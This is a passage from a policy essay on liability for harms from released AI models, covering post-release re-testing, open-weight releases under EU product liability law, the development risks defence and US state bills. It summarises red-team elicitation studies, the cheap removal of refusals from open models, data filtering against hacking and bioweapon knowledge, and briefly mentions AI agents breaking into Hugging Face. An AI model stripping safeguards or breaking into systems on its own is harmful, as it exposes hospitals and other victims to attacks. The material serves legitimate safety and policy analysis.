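Williams and Scurrell nevertheless call pharmacovigilance the closest precedent for many AI harms. They are mainly concerned with harm that builds up over months of use, such as a teenager's dependence on a companion chatbot, which no test before release could reveal. The analogy is good for such harms because the victims are known users, the harms are common enough to count, and a family or doctor can report them. Williams and Scurrell cite figures showing that recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Some of the increase must reflect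 wider use and more press attention, but there are enough cases to look for patterns.

Their proposal also goes beyond waiting for reports, combining monitoring after release with automated simulations and attacks by expert testers, all run by outsiders. They argue that developers have a commercial reason to find their models ready for sale, and that developers' staff tend to test for failures they can imagine. Supporters of drug-style monitoring can also point out that drug regulators stopped relying on spontaneous reports alone after rofecoxib.

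Small harms can also give warning of large ones. Criminals attack computers every day, and Williams and Scurrell cite an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% in 2025. A gang that can lock one hospital's computers has probably practised on easier targets, and the developer of a closed model may have records of the failed attempts. Biological weapons give much less warning. There may be no small attacks to count, and a few questions about a virus look much like a student's homework, so a regulator who waited for incidents might see nothing until the worst one.

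To find dangers like that, developers or evaluators have to retest released models with methods invented since their release. A fixed timetable would not be enough, because a six-monthly test would have only about a 15% chance of falling in the 28 days between publication of the September method and the attack. Publication of a new method should therefore trigger a test, as the Code already implies, but with a deadline of days if the method can be tried quickly.

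Somebody would have to decide which methods count, since researchers publish far more than any company could try. A body such as AISI or the AI Office could keep a short list and tell every developer when it added a method. It could circulate methods confidentially if publishing them would help attackers. The cost looks manageable for a large company. Four rounds of thorough hacking tests a year would cost about $850,000 per model, at the earlier estimate of $213,000 per round. A first round with fewer attempts would often show whether the rest were worth running.

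## When the weights are public

A developer that re-tests a closed model and finds a danger can add a filter to it. Suppose instead that the developer of the January model published its weights on 15 January 2027 and the gang downloaded them in February. The researcher's September method works on the gang's copy too, and the developer can't prevent that by changing its own copy. Yet this developer may face less liability in Europe than one that keeps its model on its own servers.

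### What still reaches a downloaded copy

The developer can publish corrected weights, and honest businesses may install them, especially if the new version is also better at their work. A gang using the model to attack hospitals with ransomware will keep the old file, which does not expire or need a connection to the developer. Changing the licence achieves even less, because many open licences cannot be revoked for copies people already have, and the gang will ignore the licence anyway.

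Hosting sites can delete the original files, but they would also have to find the altered versions that other people have uploaded. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals removed. A site that searches for exact copies will miss these, because even a small change to the weights produces a different file.

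Cloud companies that run open models for customers can filter requests, just as the developer of a closed model can. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many people will pay a company to run the model for them. But a gang with enough money can rent just the machines and load its own copy.

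The developer can still warn the makers of the hospital's software, because repaired software resists the attack whichever copy of the model the gang uses. But the copies remain dangerous. AISI calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Does the free-software exclusion apply?

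The European Union's 2024 directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If this exclusion covers the January model, the patient's family cannot sue its developer under the directive, whether or not anyone could have discovered the hacking ability.

Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. Weights do not clearly fit this description, because developers often publish them without the training data or the programs that produced them. A developer can argue that people change a model by training its weights further, so the weights alone give them most of the freedom the recital describes.

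The licence may be a bigger obstacle. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence that limits who may run a model, or for what purpose, does not give that freedom to "anyone". A developer could therefore lose the exclusion by including a clause that forbids cyberattacks, even though the clause is meant to make the release safer.

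Whether a company's free release is commercial is harder to decide. Under recital 14, which aims to avoid hampering research and innovation, putting software on an open repository does not count as marketing it unless the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. But the directive's definition of commercial supply includes products that a company gives away, and recital 26 gives sponsoring campaigns as an example. Free weights can also be a form of advertising. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro through the company's apps and programming interface, and a business that tries the free weights may later pay for the hosted version.

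The family has the better argument if the developer sells access to the same model. A university will have a much stronger claim to the exclusion, and recital 14 treats supply by non-profit organisations as non-commercial in principle. A company that publishes a research model it does not sell falls between the two. If the company requires personal data from people who download the weights, and uses that data for marketing, the supply is commercial. No court has yet applied these rules.

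The developer might also argue that a file of weights is information, because it does nothing until somebody runs it with another program. Recital 13 excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". This argument is weaker, because the same recital lists AI systems as software, and developers usually publish weights so that people can run them.

If the exclusion does apply, a company that puts non-commercial free software into its own commercial product is liable under recital 15 for defects in that software, while the original developer is not. A patient harmed by a medical chatbot built on a university's free model could sue the chatbot company. A patient harmed by the gang would have nobody worth suing under the directive, though ordinary negligence law would still apply.

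Even after a successful claim, compensation may be hard to collect from a developer outside Europe. The directive lets the claimant sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the Union, but people download weights directly, so there may be neither. In that case the claimant can ask a distributor to identify a responsible company in the Union, and a distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. A website that hosts weights might count as a distributor if it supplies them commercially. Platforms that only connect traders with consumers are liable under narrower conditions.

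### Is publishing new weights a form of control?

If the directive applies, the parties may next dispute whether the developer still controls the model. The ability to supply updates counts as control, and the developer of the January model could post new weights at any time. The family could argue that Article 4(5) requires nothing more, because it covers supplying an update and does not mention installing one. Computer and phone makers also rely on customers to install updates, yet the directive plainly treats the software as within the makers' control.

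The developer replies that new weights are a replacement rather than an update. A phone downloads a patch that changes the program already on it, whereas new weights are a separate file with no link to the old one. If being able to publish a replacement were enough, every software company still in business would control every copy it had ever released. Recital 51 also excuses a manufacturer for a missing update if supplying or installing it is beyond the manufacturer's control, and the developer cannot control whether the gang installs an update on its copy.

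That exception may not help a developer that never published a fix, because the recital's example is an owner who ignores an update the manufacturer has supplied. The exception also covers only missing updates and does not mention the development risks defence. A court could therefore find that the developer had control, excuse it for the missing update, and still hold it liable because of what people discovered in September, even though it could do nothing about that discovery.

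It would be better to judge control by the copy that caused the harm. Suppose a clinic runs its own copy of an open model, and the model gives a patient a fatal dose. If the developer had known of the fault and published corrected weights, the clinic would probably have installed them, so the developer arguably still had control of that copy. The same argument fails for the gang's copy, because the gang would never have installed the corrected weights. The directive does not expressly let control vary from one copy to another, but a court could treat each downloaded copy as a separate product, like bottles from the same factory.

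Many companies both host a model and publish its weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During that gap it plainly controlled the model, and it still controls the copy on its servers. A claimant could argue that the hosted model and the published weights are one product, which has never left the company's control. The developer would reply that the gang's copy left its control on the day it published the weights. If courts accepted the claimant's argument, publishing the weights would give little legal protection to a company that also hosts the model.

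### Who answers for an altered model

Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies an open model and supplies the modified version commercially can become its manufacturer. The table applies this rule to the January model.

| What someone does | Do they become the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| A company trains the model to advise doctors and sells the result | Probably, if the training changes the model's purpose or performance and creates or increases a risk |
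| A company adds a filter and sells access | Probably not, because the filter reduces the risk |
| A hobbyist trains out the refusals and posts the result for free | Probably not, because the supply is not commercial |
| The gang trains the model on attack code for its own use | Probably not, and few victims could collect from a gang anyway |

A new manufacturer can argue in its defence that the defect lies in a part it did not modify. This defence suits a rebuilt car, whose brakes and engine are separate, but it is harder to apply to a model, because further training can change weights throughout it. The new manufacturer's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model produces the same attack by the same method.

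The hobbyist's version is the most troubling because it may be the most dangerous, yet it makes nobody new liable. If the gang uses that version, the original developer can argue that the defect did not exist at release, when the refusals still worked. The family could answer that the model was already defective because the refusals were so easy to remove. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) would help the family, because it accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

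The definition of a substantial modification can exclude changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its first risk assessment. If a developer considered how people might retrain its model, those people might therefore not count as manufacturers, and the developer could remain the only company the victim can sue. It could pass some of the liability to them if it had given the matter no thought.

### Less control, less liability

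On the control reading of the development risks defence, an open-weight developer that lost control of its model on 15 January still has a defence if a patient dies on 25 September, but the closed developer does not. Publishing the weights made the model impossible to recall, and may also have protected the open-weight developer from liability based on what people learned later.

Part of this difference is justified, because only the closed developer could have shut its model down on 20 September. But the open-weight developer chose to give up that power when it published the weights, so its inability to shut the model down is a poor excuse for failing to do so.

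One option is to require more of developers before an open release. European courts could already do part of this by deciding that the public is entitled to expect more safety from a model that nobody can withdraw. That would make a defect easier to prove, but the developer could still use the development risks defence and argue that the defect was undiscoverable. A member state could ask to remove that defence for open-weight models, using the procedure for new exclusions. American courts could decide that reasonable testing means more testing when a mistake will be permanent.

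A stricter duty could prevent a university from releasing its model, because only the largest companies can afford elaborate tests. Removing the defence would also make careful developers liable for dangers they could not have found, since no test can use a method that nobody has invented. The duty should probably depend on what a model can do. A small model that is far weaker than others already available needs little testing, but a developer whose model may be the best open one at hacking should have to show that it tried to make the model dangerous and failed. OpenAI has tried something close to this.

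### Testing a model as an attacker would

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general capabilities stayed about the same.

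They then trained it on biology questions with a web browser, including laboratory instructions that another model had inserted errors into. Scores on many tests rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The altered model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 fell short of the level OpenAI calls "High" risk. It did about as well as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

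The team trained the model for hacking on 264 practice challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, it completed no attacks on simulated networks. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

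This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses. It gives the developer strong evidence that a well-equipped attacker could not have made the model very dangerous at the time, but it does not set a firm upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolding and had no training examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. AISI's later results with larger token limits are another reason for caution, though they came from newer models.

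OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI had retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison probably made it look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers can remove a dangerous subject from the training data instead of training a model to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on data without certain biology texts.

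The strongest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which eliminated about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version, used in the final stage, passed suspicious documents to a small AI model that decided which to keep. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. Models trained on the filtered data knew far less about topics related to biological weapons and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

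The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Earlier safeguards for open models usually failed within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still did poorly on the dangerous topics after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Another safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on harmful subjects, quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

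That attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so a determined group could do much more. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think that finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The research project that produced their test questions and documents on dangerous topics had spent more than $200,000 on them.

A serious weakness of the filtered models was that they answered questions about a relevant scientific abstract well when the team put it in the request. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. An attacker who can find the right papers may therefore need the model less, but can also use it to understand them.

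OpenAI's experience suggests that filtering of training data has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as a similar one trained without that cut, presumably because a model can learn much the same facts from half as many documents.

### Moonshot's partial cut

Hacking is harder to leave out of a model than biology, because it draws on ordinary programming. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. The model picked up the skill from general coding data and practice tasks, both of which included some security work. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security work from both and kept the rest of the coding work.

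The company tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The table gives Moonshot's figures, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
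|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but it could still do most of them. More attempts might make up much of the difference. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would solve about 96% of the tasks in six attempts. The real figure is probably lower, since the model may fail some tasks every time.

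Moonshot's comparison shows how the cuts affected the model as released, but not how it would perform if someone trained it on the missing material. There is some reason for concern, because K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, which raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5% when Moonshot left the security material in. Anyone with a copy of K3 has the same starting point. Few outsiders could match Moonshot's computing power and training methods, but a government or a large criminal group might come closer, and an attacker interested only in hacking would need to improve the model only at that.

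Refusals are much cheaper to undo. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that removing the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200. A developer that relied on refusals alone in 2026 could hardly claim that it expected them to last. The evidence for thorough filtering is better, but the experiment in *Deep Ignorance* tested small models with multiple-choice questions about biology, so it is weak evidence about a model that has trillions of weights and writes attacks.

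### The case for publishing anyway

Open release lets outsiders find dangers that a developer missed or did not report. They can run a model without the developer's permission, retrain it and examine its weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by the end of September both CAISI and Anthropic had published assessments of its hacking ability. Anthropic's team found that the model built complete attacks on a known flaw in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Vonk. If the weights had stayed private, Z.AI could have decided who tested the model and how.

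Early discovery also helps people whom the next developer's model might harm. Once someone shows that a method works on one open model, other companies can try it on theirs, and will find it harder to argue that the same danger was undiscoverable. But the discovery comes too late for the first model, because copies are already in circulation.

Public weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone, and no company or government can cut off its access, as happened to users of Claude Fable 5. Moonshot argues that open access helps people check old software that rarely gets a security review. In one of Anthropic's tests, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into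 a web page that could read a visitor's files. Those findings would be useful to both the browser's makers and the gang.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

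The added risk may also be small. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (article summarised in Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is limited because a gang that runs a model on its own machines leaves no record with the developer, and investigators may never learn which model it used. A month is also little time to plan and carry out a major attack.

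If each developer measures its model only against the best one already available, small increases in danger can accumulate while every release looks acceptable. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking in July than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, and by September ranked GLM-5.3 first. K3.1 Pro scores more than twice as high as Kimi K3 but, on Moonshot's test, adds nothing to what DeepSeek's model offers. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that danger could accumulate this way and recommended that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

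Delaying the release of weights could preserve many of the benefits of openness. AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Software makers can use the closed models during that time to find and fix flaws in their products before criminals can download a similar model. Waiting helps much less with biological weapons, which no update can stop. Developers therefore have more reason to keep knowledge of these weapons out of the weights, and to keep the weights private if they can't remove it.

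## Would liability make developers look harder or look away?

Most of these duties depend on somebody finding out what a released model can do, and the developer usually decides how hard to look for dangerous capabilities. A government could remove the development risks defence for AI models, making the developer pay for harm from any dangerous capability it missed. Supporters expect this to lead to more testing, while opponents expect fewer useful products. A badly chosen rule could also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities at all.

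### The argument for removing the defence

The argument for removal runs as follows:

1. Developers are better placed than anyone else to find the dangers in their models.
2. They will look harder if they have to pay for the dangers they miss.
3. Injured people should not bear the cost of progress.
4. The defence makes them bear it whenever nobody could have discovered the danger, so the law should remove it.

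The premise that developers know the risks best is largely true of closed models, because the developer has the weights, the usage records and a version without refusals. Manufacturers tend to resist the conclusion that they should therefore be liable. In *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues asked whether manufacturers should be liable because they know the risks best. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), consumer groups averaged 1.21 and producers −1.38. The European Commission ordered the study in the early 2000s, so it covers medicines, food and machinery, not AI.

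Even the person best placed to find a danger may be unable to find it. The defence already fails if accessible knowledge would have revealed the danger, so removing the defence would change the result only when existing methods could not have revealed it. The second premise must therefore mean that developers would invent new methods.

According to Alaimo and colleagues, the defence's effect on safety research depends on who produces the knowledge. If many companies compete, or universities do the research, the defence gives each company a clear target of keeping up with what others know. But if a few cooperating companies produce nearly all the knowledge, each new safety finding makes the defence harder for them to use, so they have a reason to stop looking. The risk of this is greatest with new, fast-developing technologies.

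AI only partly fits this description. It develops very quickly, and a few companies keep many of the best methods secret. But those companies compete, and outsiders such as AISI and METR publish their own elicitation results, so one developer that stopped looking could not hold back the whole field. The argument is mostly economic theory. Alaimo and colleagues mention American tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about their products, but do not claim that companies usually behave this way.

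The usual reply to the third premise is that customers benefit from new products and should share the risks. That is reasonable for someone who chose to use a chatbot, but it is a poor answer to the family of the hospital patient, who had never used the January model. Even so, the premise establishes only that somebody should compensate the family, which a public or industry fund could do even if the defence remained.

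### The argument for keeping it

Supporters of the defence say that a developer cannot prevent a danger that nobody can detect. The developer can't patch such a danger, but it can still release the model to fewer people at first or spend more on research. Liability would affect those decisions, though perhaps not for the better, since a developer that can't estimate a risk may abandon a useful model or ignore the risk.

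A second objection is that nobody can insure against unknown risks. Insurers told Alaimo and colleagues that they could not evaluate development risks. The team expected that removing the defence would raise premiums slightly in low-risk industries and leave high-risk ones without cover. An AI catastrophe would be similarly hard to insure because it would be rare, very expensive and unlike most past claims. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the insurer cannot check its work, and research is particularly hard to check.

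But insurers will cover some unknown risks if the law caps liability, as it does for German drug makers. Kierans and colleagues explain that America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance available to the industry, but that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. The insurance objection is therefore a better argument for capping liability than for keeping the defence.

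It is also unclear how much liability delays useful products. Alaimo and colleagues predict that removing the defence would encourage small improvements but sharply reduce radical innovation and basic research. Yet they cite American research in which product liability increased product innovation overall, except where liability was very high. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a report from the think tank ECIPE, estimates that even a small rise in perceived legal risk would significantly reduce the output of technology-intensive industries. That estimate uses broad measures of how businesses see legal risk, so it cannot isolate the effect of the defence.

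Strict liability may favour large companies, because a small one may be unable to afford the insurance. It could also favour small developers, because a company can lose only what it owns, and one with few assets may take a risk that a large company would avoid. A large company could exploit this too, by moving its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary.

### Countries without the defence

Finland and Luxembourg exclude the defence altogether, so their experience should show what removing it does. Alaimo and colleagues found no visible damage there. Finland ranked well above the European average on most measures of innovation in 2002. The researchers also found no significant disruption in the industries that Germany, France and Spain had excluded from the defence. Among the producers they surveyed, 94% took no special precautions when exporting to Finland or Luxembourg.

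Insurers did not treat exports to those countries as riskier either. Product liability insurance cost about 0.02% of sales for low-risk goods such as textiles and up to 0.5% for high-risk ones such as medicines. Insuring exports to the United States could cost two to ten times as much as insuring exports elsewhere. Alaimo and colleagues attribute the higher American cost mainly to unpredictable juries, damages and legal costs.

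This evidence weakens the claim that removing the defence would be disastrous, but it is thin. The team contacted 162 companies and producers' associations, and only 24 replied. Finland and Luxembourg are small markets, so exporters may have decided they were not worth a separate policy. Finnish companies also sold many of their products in countries that kept the defence. Removing it across the European Union could have a much larger effect.

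The comparison also provides no evidence that removing the defence made products safer. Companies rarely used the defence in court, and many settled cases in secret. Alaimo and colleagues recommended keeping it, but they relied more on theory and interviewees' opinions than on measured differences between countries. Izquierdo Grau notes that most respondents to the Commission's consultation before its 2022 proposal also opposed removing the defence.

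### When ignorance is cheaper

If a duty begins only when a developer knows of a danger, the developer can avoid the duty by not finding out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could later help claimants prove negligence. A company may therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report of a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not prove that this explains any particular company's silence, and some safety teams may fail to respond because they have too few staff.

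Other industries have had similar problems. Alaimo and colleagues describe American companies that discussed defects without writing anything down, because claimants might obtain the documents. This made communication less efficient and often left the faulty design in place. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted even though the industry formally followed its procedures.

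Good records of how a company manages risk can also reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of nuclear security that confirmed this through interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers.

An objective standard of knowledge, as in the European defence and the American duty to warn, covers what a developer ought to have known, so it removes much of the advantage of not knowing. If the September method was public and easy to try, the January developer gains little by refusing to try it.

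American claimants must still prove what a test would have found, and they have no results to show the court if nobody ran it. This evidence is easier to recover for AI than for medicines, because an expert can test the January weights years later with the methods available in January, provided the developer has kept the weights and the software around them. A law requiring developers to preserve both for every released model would cost little and make it harder for them to benefit from not testing.

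An objective standard also gives developers no reason to invent new methods, because a court can presume that a developer knew what others had discovered, but not that it knew of a method no one had invented.

### A developer decides whether to re-test

A simple calculation shows how the rules differ. Suppose the developer of a closed model is deciding whether to test it again after release and cares only about its own costs. The figures are invented, except the test's cost, which is close to the earlier estimate for a thorough round of hacking tests.

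- A re-test costs $200,000.
- There is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous capability that the re-test would find.
- There is a separate 2% chance that it has one that no existing method would find.
- Either capability, if the developer leaves it alone, has a 20% chance of causing $100 million of harm.
- A $1 million patch removes any danger that the developer finds.

The expected harm from the discoverable capability is 0.05 × 0.20 × $100 million, or $1 million. The expected harm from the undiscoverable one is 0.02 × 0.20 × $100 million, or $400,000. Re-testing costs $200,000, and the 5% chance of having to pay for the patch brings the expected cost to $250,000. Spending $250,000 to prevent $1 million of expected harm is worthwhile for society.

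The table shows what the developer itself expects to pay if victims can recover their full losses whenever it is liable.

| The developer is liable for | Cost if it does not re-test | Cost if it re-tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers it knew about | $0 | $250,000 | Do not re-test |
| Dangers it should have known about | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | Re-test |
| All dangers (strict liability) | $1,400,000 | $650,000 | Re-test |

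The developer saves $250,000 by not re-testing under the "knew" rule, but saves $750,000 by re-testing under either of the other rules. Strict liability adds $400,000 to the cost of both choices, so it gives the developer no extra reason to use an existing test.

Strict liability gives the developer a reason to invent better methods of finding dangers. Suppose $100,000 of research would reveal half of the dangers that existing methods miss. Under strict liability, the research would reduce the developer's expected liability payments by $200,000 and add $10,000 to its expected patching costs. Under the "should have known" rule, the research would save the developer nothing, because the developer was not liable for those dangers anyway.

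The "should have known" rule also works only if victims can prove their claims often enough. If they succeed less than a quarter of the time, not re-testing costs the developer less than $250,000, so it again does not re-test. Records can make this worse. Suppose victims win half their claims when there was no re-test, but courts would conclude from the records of a re-test that the remaining danger was discoverable too. The developer then expects to pay $500,000 if it does not re-test and $650,000 if it does. Strict liability avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the developer knew.

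No liability rule works well if the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose the discoverable capability has a 0.2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is still $1 million. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most a tenth of that harm. It expects to save only $100,000 in liability by re-testing, less than the $250,000 cost, so it would have no financial reason to look even under strict liability.

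### Making it worthwhile to look

A law could go further than the drug rule that a report is not an admission, and stop claimants from using a developer's safety reports against it in court. Complete secrecy would be unfair to victims, who may have no other evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but let claimants obtain the underlying test results and show what the developer did next. Developers would still have some reason to fear their own test results, so protected reporting is not enough by itself.

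A safe harbour would reduce or remove liability for a developer that promptly discloses a danger and acts on it. This can work only if the developer would otherwise be liable. Under the "knew" rule, a developer that does not re-test is already free of liability, so the safe harbour gives it no added protection. The protection should end if the developer discloses a danger but then fails to take reasonable steps to reduce it.

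A safe harbour may work best by making the development risks defence conditional on re-testing. In the example, a developer that re-tested and patched would pay $250,000, while one that did not would pay $1.4 million. The saving from re-testing would rise from $750,000 to $1.15 million, and careful developers would not pay for dangers nobody could find.

Alaimo and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which a company could escape liability for an unknown defect only if it had done reasonable research into the possible dangers and had not been reckless in releasing the product. They acknowledge that courts would find it hard to decide what research was reasonable, and they would limit the rule to large cases. They also suggest letting each company choose between accepting liability for undiscoverable defects and keeping the defence in return for monitoring its products, supporting independent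 research and paying into a compensation fund.

Mandatory re-testing does not depend on how much a developer could lose in court. If a regulator detects half of all skipped tests, a fine of more than $500,000 would make the re-test in the example worthwhile for the developer, even if the possible harm is $10 billion. Mandatory re-testing would also fix the problem with the "knew" rule, because a developer that had to run the test would know the result. But it covers only the tests the regulator thinks to require, and a developer could run them badly, so someone has to check how they are run.

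A compensation fund is the most direct way to help victims. Denmark's fund for injuries from medicines pays even when the development risks defence would protect the manufacturer, and Sweden and Finland offer similar cover. European countries also have funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. An AI fund could pay the patient's family when nobody can identify the model the gang used.

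A fund does not by itself make anyone more careful, so Alaimo and colleagues propose an industry fund that companies would own and earn interest from. It would compensate victims without proof of fault. Payouts would reduce every company's income, and a careless company would also have to pay from its own assets. For AI, the fund could charge less to developers that re-test promptly. It would still need government support after a catastrophe. Alaimo and colleagues cite mad cow disease, which they estimate cost the livestock industry €90 billion, far more than the makers of cattle feed could pay.

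### The European debate

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It might have helped the hospital, which cannot use the product liability directive to recover its own losses. It was separate from that directive and would not have removed the development risks defence.

The European Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments. He said the AI Act and the new product liability directive already covered some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

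Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. This is a weaker argument for a new law to protect consumers from 9 December, when the product liability directive starts to treat AI software much like a charger. The argument is stronger for businesses and for victims of a model that escapes during testing, because the directive doesn't protect them well.

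Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But Axel Voss, a German conservative from the same side, proposed international inspections with mandatory testing before release, incident reports and liability requirements. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's Sam Altman also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

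Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), links the renewed interest in liability to such incidents, which led several members to argue that existing law does not fully protect people or businesses from harmful experiments by AI companies. Their argument is mainly about who can sue and for what. A government that wants to remove the development risks defence for AI models would still have to use the directive's procedure for new exclusions.

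### Illinois and Congress

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), introduced in February 2026, would instead have shielded developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

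To qualify for protection, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on its tests. The protocol would have to describe how the developer monitors a model it runs itself, but the developer would not have to follow the protocol after release to qualify. It could therefore keep its protection without testing the model again. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so the bill would create something close to the "knew" rule.

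The thresholds would also mean that a developer could be liable under ordinary law if its model caused one death, but protected if it caused a hundred. The protection would apply to the disasters for which a company's limited assets already weaken its reason to be careful.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little. Law professor Anat Lior said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter in law for highly dangerous activities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI later withdrew its support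 after public criticism.

Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The state's main AI safety law is instead SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of large developers of advanced models. The audits are annual, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, according to the Daily Herald.

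SB 315 gives injured people no way to claim compensation, as the Legal Examiner points out. Its audits could make it harder for a developer to ignore a danger, but they may come too late. Even if the auditors re-tested every model, an annual audit would be even less likely than a six-monthly test to fall between the September method's publication and the attack.

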